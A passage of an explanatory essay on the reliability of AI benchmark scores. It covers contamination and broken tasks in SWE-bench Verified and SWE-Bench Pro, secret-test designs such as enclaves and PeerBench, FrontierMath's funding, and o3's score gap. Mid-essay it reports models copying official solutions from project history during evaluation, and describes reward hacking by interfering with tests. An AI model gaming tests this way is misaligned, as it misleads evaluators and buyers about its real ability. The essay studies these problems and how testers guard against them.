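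No outsider in the comparisons above used the developer's exact setup, so some developers' scores could still be wrong. If an outsider ran GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's scaffold, effort setting and tasks and got about 76%, differences in setup would explain the gap. If the result was still 69%, OpenAI would need to explain its higher score.

Comparing results task by task would be an easier check. OpenAI's and Vals AI's scores for GPT-5.2 differ by 21 tasks out of 500. With both sides' logs, a reader could look at the tasks that only OpenAI's run solved and see whether the model had used a better tool, worked longer or found the answer in a file.

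The results from GPQA Diamond are the best reason to doubt that developers invent figures. A company willing to make up a programming score would have much the same reason to make up a science score, yet outsiders who rerun this science test nearly always get about the same result as the developer. This is probably not just because GPQA Diamond is cheap and easy to check, since a dishonest company that feared exposure would also have avoided cheating on SWE-bench Verified, which outsiders ran on dozens of models. More likely, developers choose a setup in which their model does well and report the result accurately. A buyer who uses the model in another setup should expect worse performance.

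### Are the models that outsiders check typical?

The comparisons mostly cover well-known models from large developers, tested on popular public benchmarks. Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores used only each developer's best model. SPAR lists as a limitation that it depends on models with scores from both developers and outside testers. Companies know that outsiders will test a flagship model within days, so they have reason to be careful with its figures. A small company whose model nobody else tests has less reason to be careful, as does any company reporting results on an internal benchmark.

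Selection can also make developers look worse than they are. Outsiders are more likely to investigate a suspicious score, and journalists are more likely to write about a large gap. The o1 result became news because the gap was 19 points. A dispute over o3's score on the mathematics test FrontierMath, described in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, also became news, as did one over Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Both disputes were mainly about which version of the model the company had tested. Famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how often scores fail to hold up.

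Tables such as Vals AI's are more useful for that purpose because the tester runs nearly every important model, whether or not anyone doubts its score. It would be even better to choose published scores at random, including those for obscure models and unpopular benchmarks, and try to reproduce each one with the developer's own settings. For most scores, this would be impossible because the developers haven't published those settings.

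## Does a public benchmark keep measuring what it claims to measure?

Vals AI, a third party, scored Claude Opus 5 at 97% on SWE-bench Verified, and another outsider who repeated the run would probably get a similar score. But the score is suspiciously high. OpenAI had reported in February 2026 that at least 82 of the 500 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even with correct code. A model that failed only 15 tasks must have passed at least 67 of those 82.

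The model may have guessed what the hidden tests required, recalled the original solutions from its training, or found them during the evaluation. A rerun would give about 97% in all three cases, so replication cannot show which one occurred.

### The faults in SWE-bench Verified

The tasks come from the original SWE-bench of 2023, which drew on the history of 12 Python projects. Each task starts with the code as it was before a fix. The model cannot see the tests that came with the original fix, and its own change has to pass them without breaking anything that worked before. For the Verified version, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

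By early 2026, progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

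- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They insisted on details of the original fix that the task description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for features that the description never asks for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The task pylint-4551 has tests that are too narrow. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, the labels programmers use to show what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests start by loading a function of that name. A model could get every diagram right with a differently named function and still fail, because the tests would stop with an error before checking any diagrams.

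For example, one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that are too wide. A programmer had fixed three bugs in one function at the same time. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. But those tasks may have the opposite fault, tests so lenient that wrong solutions pass, and OpenAI was unlikely to find such tests by looking at tasks that a model had failed.

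### What the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points. One of them involves Django, a web framework. The tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's working mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. (The working also mentioned hidden tests, so the model had recognised that this was a test.)

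OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task in the benchmark: the chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task's ID, its description, the original fix and the tests. It got 15 turns to make the other model reveal details of the task, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. Since GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. Staff then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

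All three models recalled some of the original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce details of its description and the corrected line of code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file and function that contained it. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. Its answer included a check for a missing password, which was in the original fix but not in the hint, although many programmers could guess the fix from the hint.

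A model that recites a fix has almost certainly seen it, but a model may also have learned from a fix it does not recite. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it gives no figures for this and does not report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination. OpenAI may be right that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, but the evidence it published is not enough to show this.

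### SWE-Bench Pro's short reign

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, because contamination seemed rarer there. The same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder cases, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI published no comparable check of Pro's descriptions and tests, although faulty tests had been half of its complaint about Verified.

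That check came on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, the best models' scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents built on Codex investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

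Some tests were too strict, as in Verified, while others were so lenient that incomplete work could pass. Some descriptions left out requirements or were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

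| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that engineers reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Faulty tasks | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

OpenAI found faults in a larger share of Pro than of Verified when the faults are counted against each whole benchmark. Pro's headline figure is lower, 30% against 59.4%, because it is a share of all tasks, while Verified's is a share of only the hard tasks. The comparison is rough because OpenAI reviewed a smaller part of Verified and chose the tasks differently.

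The best score on Pro, 80.3%, is also higher than the benchmark's faults would suggest. A model with that score has passed about 587 tasks. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the agents' labels, only about 30 tasks had tests that were too lenient, so at least 26 of the passes must have been on tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. Either many of the "broken" tasks are harder than they should be but still possible, or the models had information that the description did not give them.

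OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because its own models compete on the benchmark. It published the audit in the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on a version of Pro run by Artificial Analysis, compared with between 64 and 84 on other tests. But Pro's 731 tasks are public, so anyone can check an example such as the two spaces. Checking the 30% is harder because, as Ganhotra pointed out, OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks.

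Another company had already used Pro's public tasks to examine the benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that in May Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, drew 30 tasks at random from Pro and had ten model configurations try each one three times. A language model then judged whether each attempt solved the problem. Based on those judgments, Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted bad ones 8.5% of the time.

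VentureBeat gives a total error rate of 32%, which only makes sense if the 24% and 8.5% are shares of all attempts. If they were shares of the correct and the incorrect solutions respectively, the total would fall between them.

Datacurve supports OpenAI's general conclusion, but it isn't neutral either. It published its criticism of Pro on the day it launched DeepSWE as a rival.

### New questions of the same kind

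The most direct way to look for contamination is to search the training data for the test's questions, but for most models only the developer can do that. Bean and colleagues recommend adding a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters, to a benchmark's files. Developers can then filter the files out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on them. A canary would not have protected SWE-bench, because its reports and fixes were on public websites before anyone made them into a benchmark.

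Outsiders can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. In 2019, researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored lower on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. GSM1k is a later set of new questions modelled on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues note that scores dropped significantly on new questions similar to GSM8K's, and consider contamination the likely cause.

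A lower score on a new test does not by itself prove contamination, because the new questions may be harder. Suppose two models score 90% on an old test, then 85% and 72% on a new one. Greater difficulty could explain the 5 points that both models lost. The second model lost another 13 points, which need a different explanation, and contamination is an obvious candidate.

This reasoning works only if the two tests are closely matched. DeepSWE, the nearest recent equivalent in programming, was not designed to match SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and VentureBeat takes this as a hint that the older test overstated some models' abilities. But DeepSWE's solutions average 668 added lines of code, against 120 for Pro, and longer tasks are likely to lower weak models' scores the most.

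Results from two of OpenAI's models support the simpler explanation. In CAIS's command-line runs on Pro, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and its mini version scored 38.3%. On DeepSWE, in a similarly basic scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 56% and the mini version 24%. Contamination could explain the wider gap on DeepSWE only if Pro's leaked answers had helped the mini version far more than GPT-5.4, and there is no obvious reason why they would have.

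DeepSWE is more useful as a fresh test than as a detector of contamination. Its tasks were new, so no solutions were online for models to train on. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, the typical project in DeepSWE supplies only one task, while Pro draws its much larger set of tasks from about forty projects. Familiarity with one project therefore raises a model's score less on DeepSWE than on Pro.

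However, a benchmark's tasks do not stay fresh. Datacurve published all the tasks and the full records of the models' attempts, so outsiders can check its claims, but developers can also train on the material. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows how quickly testers now replace benchmarks. The company added DeepSWE to its index in June 2026 and replaced it with FrontierCode in October. The current version of FrontierCode keeps its tasks private, which makes it harder to train on them but creates other problems.

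### When rankings survive and scores do not

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks people should trust them for how they rank models rather than for the scores. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that these rankings are their main scientific product. The scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one.

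His evidence comes mostly from image recognition in the 2010s. Models ranked about the same on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers later built ImageNot, which matched ImageNet's size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same again. By the usual statistical rules, the rankings should not have matched so closely, because researchers had tuned their models to the same public test pictures for years.

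Hardt sees two reasons why language models' rankings are less stable. The first is that each developer gathers its own training data from the internet, whereas image models were trained on a common set of pictures. A language model trained on far more material that resembles the test can therefore beat a better model trained on less of it.

He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, which would even out their preparation. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, but would need the developer's help for most others. The test would also measure the model after extra training, whereas buyers use it as sold.

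The second reason is that developers and testers now combine many tests into one ranking, which can depend on models that are not in contention. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and loses to it on a third. A leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models join the ranking, finishing behind both A and B on the first two tests but between them on the third. A is now fourth on the third test, so its average place becomes 2.0. B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model's answers have changed.

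Hardt's argument weakens the case for developer attestation even when developers are honest. If scores mean little outside the test that produced them, a buyer learns less from a developer's single accurate score than from one tester's comparison of many models. But the comparison helps only if the models were about equally prepared for the test, and outsiders usually can't check that.

### Answers found during the test

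A model can also come across the answers during the test. In January 2026, the developer IQuestLab announced that its open-weight programming model, IQuest-Coder-V1, had scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which would have narrowly beaten the best model from any large company at the time. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* explains that IQuestLab had used an outdated version of the test environment, in which the model could read later changes to each project, including the fix it was supposed to write. After a rerun in the official environment, IQuestLab corrected the score to 76.2%.

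The 5.2 points amount to 26 tasks. An outsider who repeated the run in the same outdated environment would probably have got about 81%, confirming the wrong figure. The error was exposed because IQuestLab had published logs of everything the model did, and members of the public worked out from an online discussion what had gone wrong. In a Hacker News discussion that included denysvitali and s-macke, sabareesh took the published logs as a reason to assume an honest oversight. The project page, IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, now offers the evaluation code and the logs alongside the corrected score.

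Some larger developers' models did similar things on SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied the official solution from the project's history in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. These copies made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Google's models copied in around 1% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Datacurve reviewed only about 90 attempts per model, so 12% is about eleven attempts.

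Subtracting the copied passes from the score would be a mistake, because Opus 4.6 could probably have solved many of the tasks whose solutions it copied. Anthropic reported that the model scored 53.4% on Pro. If a quarter of those passes had depended on copying, subtracting them would leave about 40%. But the model still scored 56.7% when CAIS closed off the project history and blocked access to the site that hosts the code. CAIS used a different scaffold, though, and warns that its fixes may not stop every method of copying.

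Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in mid-June, and The Decoder gives copying as the reason. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. The index averages three tests, so replacing GPT-5.5's score of 31 on Pro with about 64 on DeepSWE accounts for the entire rise. The order of the leading models therefore depended on whether the index included a test on which some of them could copy.

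Testers have two main defences against copying. Epoch AI blocks access to the later history and the internet. This makes copying difficult, but it also makes the test less realistic, because programmers normally have the internet. Artificial Analysis lets models go online in FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, then examines what they did there. A model may read documentation or install software, but its attempt scores zero if it finds the solution online. A model that looks for the solution, fails to find it and then does the work keeps its points.

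Models can also exploit the scoring instead of solving the task, which is known as reward hacking. For example, they can interfere with the tests or do only as much as a lenient test checks. The newest version of Terminal-Bench separates the grading more strictly from the model's code. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of attempts that passed the tests but lost their points for reward hacking.

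Deciding what counts as cheating takes judgement, and on these tests language models provide much of it. Artificial Analysis uses Claude Sonnet 5 to review passing attempts on Terminal-Bench, and Claude Opus 5.5 to judge doubtful ones on FrontierCode. Anthropic's models therefore help decide whether its competitors' models keep their points. Artificial Analysis has published the full instructions for the Terminal-Bench judge, so outsiders can at least inspect those.

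### Do benchmarks define what they measure?

Even without leaks or broken tasks, a benchmark may measure something other than what its name suggests. SWE-Bench Pro is meant to show how well a model can program, but its prompt includes an instruction not to modify the tests. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and ran their own tests in only 18% and 28% of attempts on Pro, compared with more than 80% on DeepSWE, which has no such instruction. Pro may therefore have measured how well the models program when they skip writing and running their own tests, a step that good programmers take.

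Desai and colleagues looked for this kind of problem by grouping the benchmarks they compared according to what the makers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. If these labels are accurate, two reasoning tests should rank models in much the same order, and a reasoning test and a knowledge test should agree less.

The labels often failed this check. Rankings from tests of different capabilities agreed about as well as rankings from tests of the same capability, so "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores may largely reflect one general ability. By contrast, rankings from safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly, so a model that looks safe on one test may look much worse on another. In some cases, the format of the questions predicted agreement better than their subject did.

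Weak agreement between two tests of bias does not prove that either is bad, because they may measure different, equally real kinds of bias. BBQ-accuracy is more worrying. It ranks models much as reasoning tests do, yet Desai and colleagues found that it is often the only bias test companies report for new commercial models.

Some of the problems begin with how benchmarks define what they measure. Bean and colleagues' Oxford-led review of 445 benchmark papers found that 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that experts disagree about the concept or have no clear definition of it, as with "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the papers therefore offered a widely accepted definition. In addition, 61.2% described the quality as a combination of several abilities, and a single score cannot show which of them a model lacks.

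The choice of tasks often makes a benchmark score weaker evidence for the claim it is meant to support. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% relied partly or wholly on material that happened to be available, which can differ from the intended subject in ways that are easy to miss. For example, problems from the AIME mathematics competition use numbers chosen so that students can work without a calculator. A high score on them would not predict how well a model calculates with less convenient numbers.

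The review has its own weaknesses. A language model did the first screening, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). It covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as an example of a fairly good benchmark. Its makers wrote new questions, had people check them, and said plainly that it contains school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. They also presented it as a way to study reasoning. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid test of school mathematics, even though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about calling it a test of "logical reasoning", because the problems also test reading comprehension and nobody has separated the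 two skills.

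## Can secret test questions be both uncontaminated and trustworthy?

OpenAI and Datacurve could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public, but public tasks can also be used for training. Hiding the questions keeps them out of training data, but it also stops outsiders from checking them, rerunning the test or re-marking the answers. Outsiders then have to trust whoever keeps the questions, just as they have to trust a developer that reports its own results.

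A keeper can distort results through the choice of questions, without falsifying any answers. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, imagine two models, A and B, that each solve half of all the tasks of some kind. If the keeper builds the test from tasks that A solves and B fails, A scores 100% and B scores zero. They see a similar bias in Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. That puts those five at a disadvantage against any newer model.

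### What each design protects

The simplest design is a fully private set of questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues describe one example, Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Scale AI describes its general method but publishes neither the questions nor the scoring thresholds, and it excludes models that may already have seen the questions. These measures make it difficult to train on the test, but readers have to trust Scale AI on the quality of the questions, the marking and the equal treatment of models. Scale AI also sells training data to developers, so a client could benefit from data that resembles the test even if no question leaks.

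A keeper can also publish a sample of the questions and hide the rest. Outsiders can then see what the questions are like and test their software on the sample. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard hidden ones, contamination is a likely reason. The sample has to be typical, though, and drawing it at random would prevent the keeper from hand-picking the best questions.

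Replacing questions on a schedule protects a test because a model cannot have trained on questions written after its training ended. Truong and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten old problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, adds new questions every month. But scores from different months come from different questions, so a three-point rise may reflect a better model or easier questions. The keeper can check by rerunning old models on the new questions, if those models are still available. Someone also has to keep writing questions, and LiveBench depends on a single team.

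If the keeper publishes the questions after use, everyone can check them, but buyers may have relied on a ranking for months before anyone discovers errors in the answer key. The keeper also needs a new set of questions for the next test.

A cryptographic commitment lets the keeper prove later that the questions did not change. Before testing, the keeper runs the file of questions, answers and scoring code through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same string. The keeper publishes the string, runs the test and later releases the file, and anyone can then hash the file and compare. (The keeper should add some random characters to the file first. Otherwise, somebody who guessed its contents could confirm the guess by hashing it.)

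The commitment stops the keeper from secretly dropping questions after seeing the results. Suppose a favoured model gets 120 of 200 questions right, or 60%. If the keeper removed 20 of the questions the model failed, its score would rise to 67%. A commitment would expose this only if the keeper later released the file, and it would not show that the questions were good or that no developer had received a copy in advance.

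### Sending the questions to the company under test

The keeper of a secret test can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending the questions to anyone else. To test a closed model, the keeper has to send every question in readable form to servers run by the developer or a hosting company, so a single run exposes the whole set. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college admission test, where each student can remember and pass on only a little of the test.

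The answer key stays with the keeper, but a developer that stored the questions could pay experts to solve them or to write similar ones. It could also train on the questions by accident if they ended up among the customer requests it uses as training data. Either could inflate the scores of the developer's later models, though not those of the model under test, which has already been trained.

Keepers have mostly relied on contracts and on developers' promises not to log the questions, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain. The alternative was for the developer to hand over the model itself, which few would do. Their employer, Google DeepMind, took part in a pilot of a third option in 2026, which uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read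 it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the steps:

1. The developer or the evaluator rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud company.
2. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running, and both sides check that it is the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, each over an encrypted connection.
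4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its code, provided those parts use only functions from an approved list that cannot send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the results and shuts down.

AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way on safety prompts that no model had processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested the model with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. OpenMined wrote the software that managed the exchange.

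The protection was weaker than the name "double-blind" suggests. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer do not collude, but here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. Some of the code that ran the model was also Google's, and AVERI accepted this although it could not inspect all of that code. A Google service also signed and verified the report on what software the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, disclose all this and plan to improve it. A more convincing trial would use a cloud and a verification service not run by Google.

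Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took up most of the effort. Computing power isn't the obstacle, since the enclave adds less than 5% to the cost of computation. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on such methods by OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Even a perfect enclave would only hide the questions from the developer. The public still could not judge whether the questions were good, and the paper on the pilot does not report how Gemini scored.

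### FrontierMath and its owner

An enclave does not help if a developer already has the questions. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, when earlier models had scored under 2%. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support the same day. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post by an Epoch AI contractor on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper had not mentioned the funding.

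More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports the contractor's claim that the mathematicians did not know of OpenAI's role and that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had both the problems and the solutions, except for a hold-out set of 50.
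- For those 50, OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions.
- Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

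Epoch AI acknowledges that it was free to tell the mathematicians an AI company was paying, so the contract does not excuse its silence.

Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that an "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set" allowed Epoch AI to verify models' abilities independently. This overstated the safeguard, because Epoch AI was still finalising the set and OpenAI was going to see the problems.

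A hold-out set of 50 problems is also too small to detect any but severe contamination. If a model scores about 25% on both those 50 problems and the other 250, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so only a gap of more than about 13 points would clearly stand out from chance. If training on the solutions had raised a model's score from 15% to 25%, the hold-out set would probably have missed it.

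There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and it had agreed verbally not to. But owning the problems gave it an advantage even without training on them, because it could run the test in-house as often as it liked and learn which settings worked best, while its competitors had to wait for Epoch AI's results.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such arrangements from the outset. It did not promise to stop selling benchmarks to developers, and OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems. Readers can inspect the code Epoch AI uses for FrontierMath but can see models' replies only for ten public problems, so they can check the method but hardly any of the marking.

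### Keepers without a model to sell

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, labels a score "verified" if it ran the test itself on hidden tasks. Developers can test their own models on the public tasks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. For the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept two hidden sets. It used a "semi-private" set to test commercial models through their APIs and reserved the other for a contest in which entrants' programs ran without internet access. A leak through an API would therefore not have spoiled the contest.

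Verification prevents developers from inventing or mismarking scores, but it gives a lot of power to one organization, ARC Prize, which writes the puzzles, keeps them and decides how to run the models. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in two scaffolds shows how much the choice of scaffold can matter. ARC Prize published both scores, and readers could understand the difference without seeing any hidden puzzles.

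The US standards agency NIST, which has no model to sell, has for years tested companies' face recognition software on images that it often keeps secret even after the test. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) extends this approach to AI models more generally. Organisations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in its own closed environment. Participation is voluntary, and NIST plans to publish each model's name and scores with a measure of uncertainty.

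The programme started in July 2026 with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests:

| Task | Number of trials |
|---|---|
| Recognise the state of a quantum dot, a tiny device that traps single electrons, from a plot of measurements | 641 |
| Judge from an image whether software has correctly identified variants in a stretch of human DNA | 10,000 |
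| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety emergency | 3,000 |

The only model with results at the launch was an open-source one from autumn 2025, which NIST calls "Example Model 1". The long-term plan is to have hundreds of tests and include the leading commercial models, whose developers would have to agree to take part. NIST's *FAQs* warn that, until there are many more tests, readers shouldn't assume a model will do as well on other data.

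One of the first scores is worse than a model would get by always giving the same answer. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the example model an average error rate of 0.56 on the DNA task, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.57. The measure is the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate, so always giving the same answer would make one rate 0 and the other 1, for a score of 0.5. With 10,000 trials, chance doesn't explain the difference. The model may consistently misread the images, or the instructions or answer key may be faulty. A geneticist could probably find out which from a few dozen of the images, but they are secret.

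### Hiding the content and publishing the design

Truong and colleagues argue that benchmark makers should publish a test's design but keep its content secret. The design covers the ability that the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it measures that ability. The content includes the questions and answers, the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct, and the formula that turns the marks into a score.

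Their reason for hiding the formula comes from economics. A developer that knows programming counts for most of the score can neglect everything else, so hiding the weights forces it to improve in every area. Truong and colleagues also cite models in which secrecy backfires, for instance because some developers pool their results to work out what a hidden test contains, which puts the others at a disadvantage.

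Hiding the scoring rule seems a mistake in most cases, because readers need it to understand the result. For example, giving credit for partly finished tasks more than doubled Muse Spark 1.3's score on OSWorld 2.0. Test keepers can publish a rule such as "only complete success counts" without revealing any questions or answers.

The proposal's best precedent is the SAT. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the questions secret but publishes studies of how well scores predict students' university grades, which outsiders can use to judge the test. An equivalent for AI would compare benchmark scores with how well models do in actual jobs, but developers would often have replaced the models by the time such studies came out. None of the benchmarks that Truong and colleagues examined fully meets their ideal.

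### Many keepers instead of one

Wohnig and colleagues want to divide the keeper's job among many people, whom they call validators. Their proposal, PeerBench, dates from October 2025 and has a working prototype. They intend it to supplement open benchmarks, which would remain available for practice. A round would last about a month:

1. Validators prove their identity and put down a deposit, which they lose if they misbehave.
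2. Each validator writes secret questions and publishes a hash of them.
3. The validators put their questions to the registered models and publish hashes of the replies.
4. A public source of random numbers selects some of the questions. Validators have to reveal these along with the replies, and other validators check them against the hashes and rerun them.
5. At the end of the round, the validators publish everything and retire the questions for good.
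6. They rate the quality of one another's tests, and tests with better ratings count for more in the final scores.

Only models released before the validators wrote the questions may take part, so a leak through the API comes too late to affect training. Developers must also enter before the round starts, which keeps them from hiding a bad result.

The hashes can't stop a validator from giving the questions to a friendly developer before publishing anything. Wohnig and colleagues expect such cheating to make validators' scores disagree. But a model might also do unusually well on one validator's questions because it is good at the subject they cover.

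The rating system has its own problems. Validators rate the tests after seeing the scores, so they could mark down a test on which their favourite model did badly. A reviewer's reputation also depends on agreeing with the final verdict, so a reviewer who alone noticed a real error would lose reputation. Wohnig and colleagues leave designing a collusion-resistant scoring system to future work. They also say that models should run in a sealed environment, but in their workflow validators send questions to the developers' own servers, where a developer could swap in a different model for the test.

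### How would anyone find a faulty secret question?

While the questions are still in use, a keeper can publish the harness, the settings, the scoring rule, a hash of the questions, and any agreement that gives somebody money or access. It has to withhold the full logs, because they contain the questions, but it could publish a table showing which models passed each question, from which others could calculate standard errors. Outsiders still cannot reproduce the result until the keeper releases the questions and they can rerun the test. Until then, the method and the governance can be called open, but the test as a whole cannot.

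Faulty questions are the hardest problem with secret tests. FutureHouse found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI found broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because they could read the questions. With a secret set, a table showing which models passed each question would give some hints. If weak models pass a question and the best ones fail it, the answer key may be wrong. If every model fails it, the question may be broken or just very hard, and someone would have to read it to find out which.

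A random sample would help a lot. The keeper would commit to the whole set, use a public source of random numbers to pick 20 questions, and then publish those or show them to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement. If 30% of the questions were faulty, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, the sample would contain about six faulty questions, and the chance of it containing none would be less than one in a thousand. If only 1% were faulty, the sample would miss them all about four times out of five, but so few faults would do little damage to the scores.

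Developers can also find errors in the test. When a keeper tests a closed model through the API, the developer can read the questions and has good reason to report errors in the answer key that lower its score, but less reason to report those that raise it. An enclave would prevent these reports by hiding the questions from the developer, so a keeper who uses one has a greater need for outside reviewers.

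## Is the model that was tested the model that people use?

A benchmark score may not describe the model that people use, even if the questions are sound and the tester is honest. A developer may submit one version of a model for testing and release another, or test many versions and publish only the highest score, which is partly due to luck.

### o3 before and after its release

OpenAI, which had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, demonstrated its model o3 in December 2024 with a score on it that Fortune put at "a shade over 25%". The company released o3 on 16 April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI published a score of about 10% two days later. Dataconomy (2025) reports that two of OpenAI's smaller models, o3-mini-high and o4-mini, did better than o3.

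Several things had changed since December:

- The model. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version. BusinessGhana quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the released o3 was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, so its benchmark results might differ.
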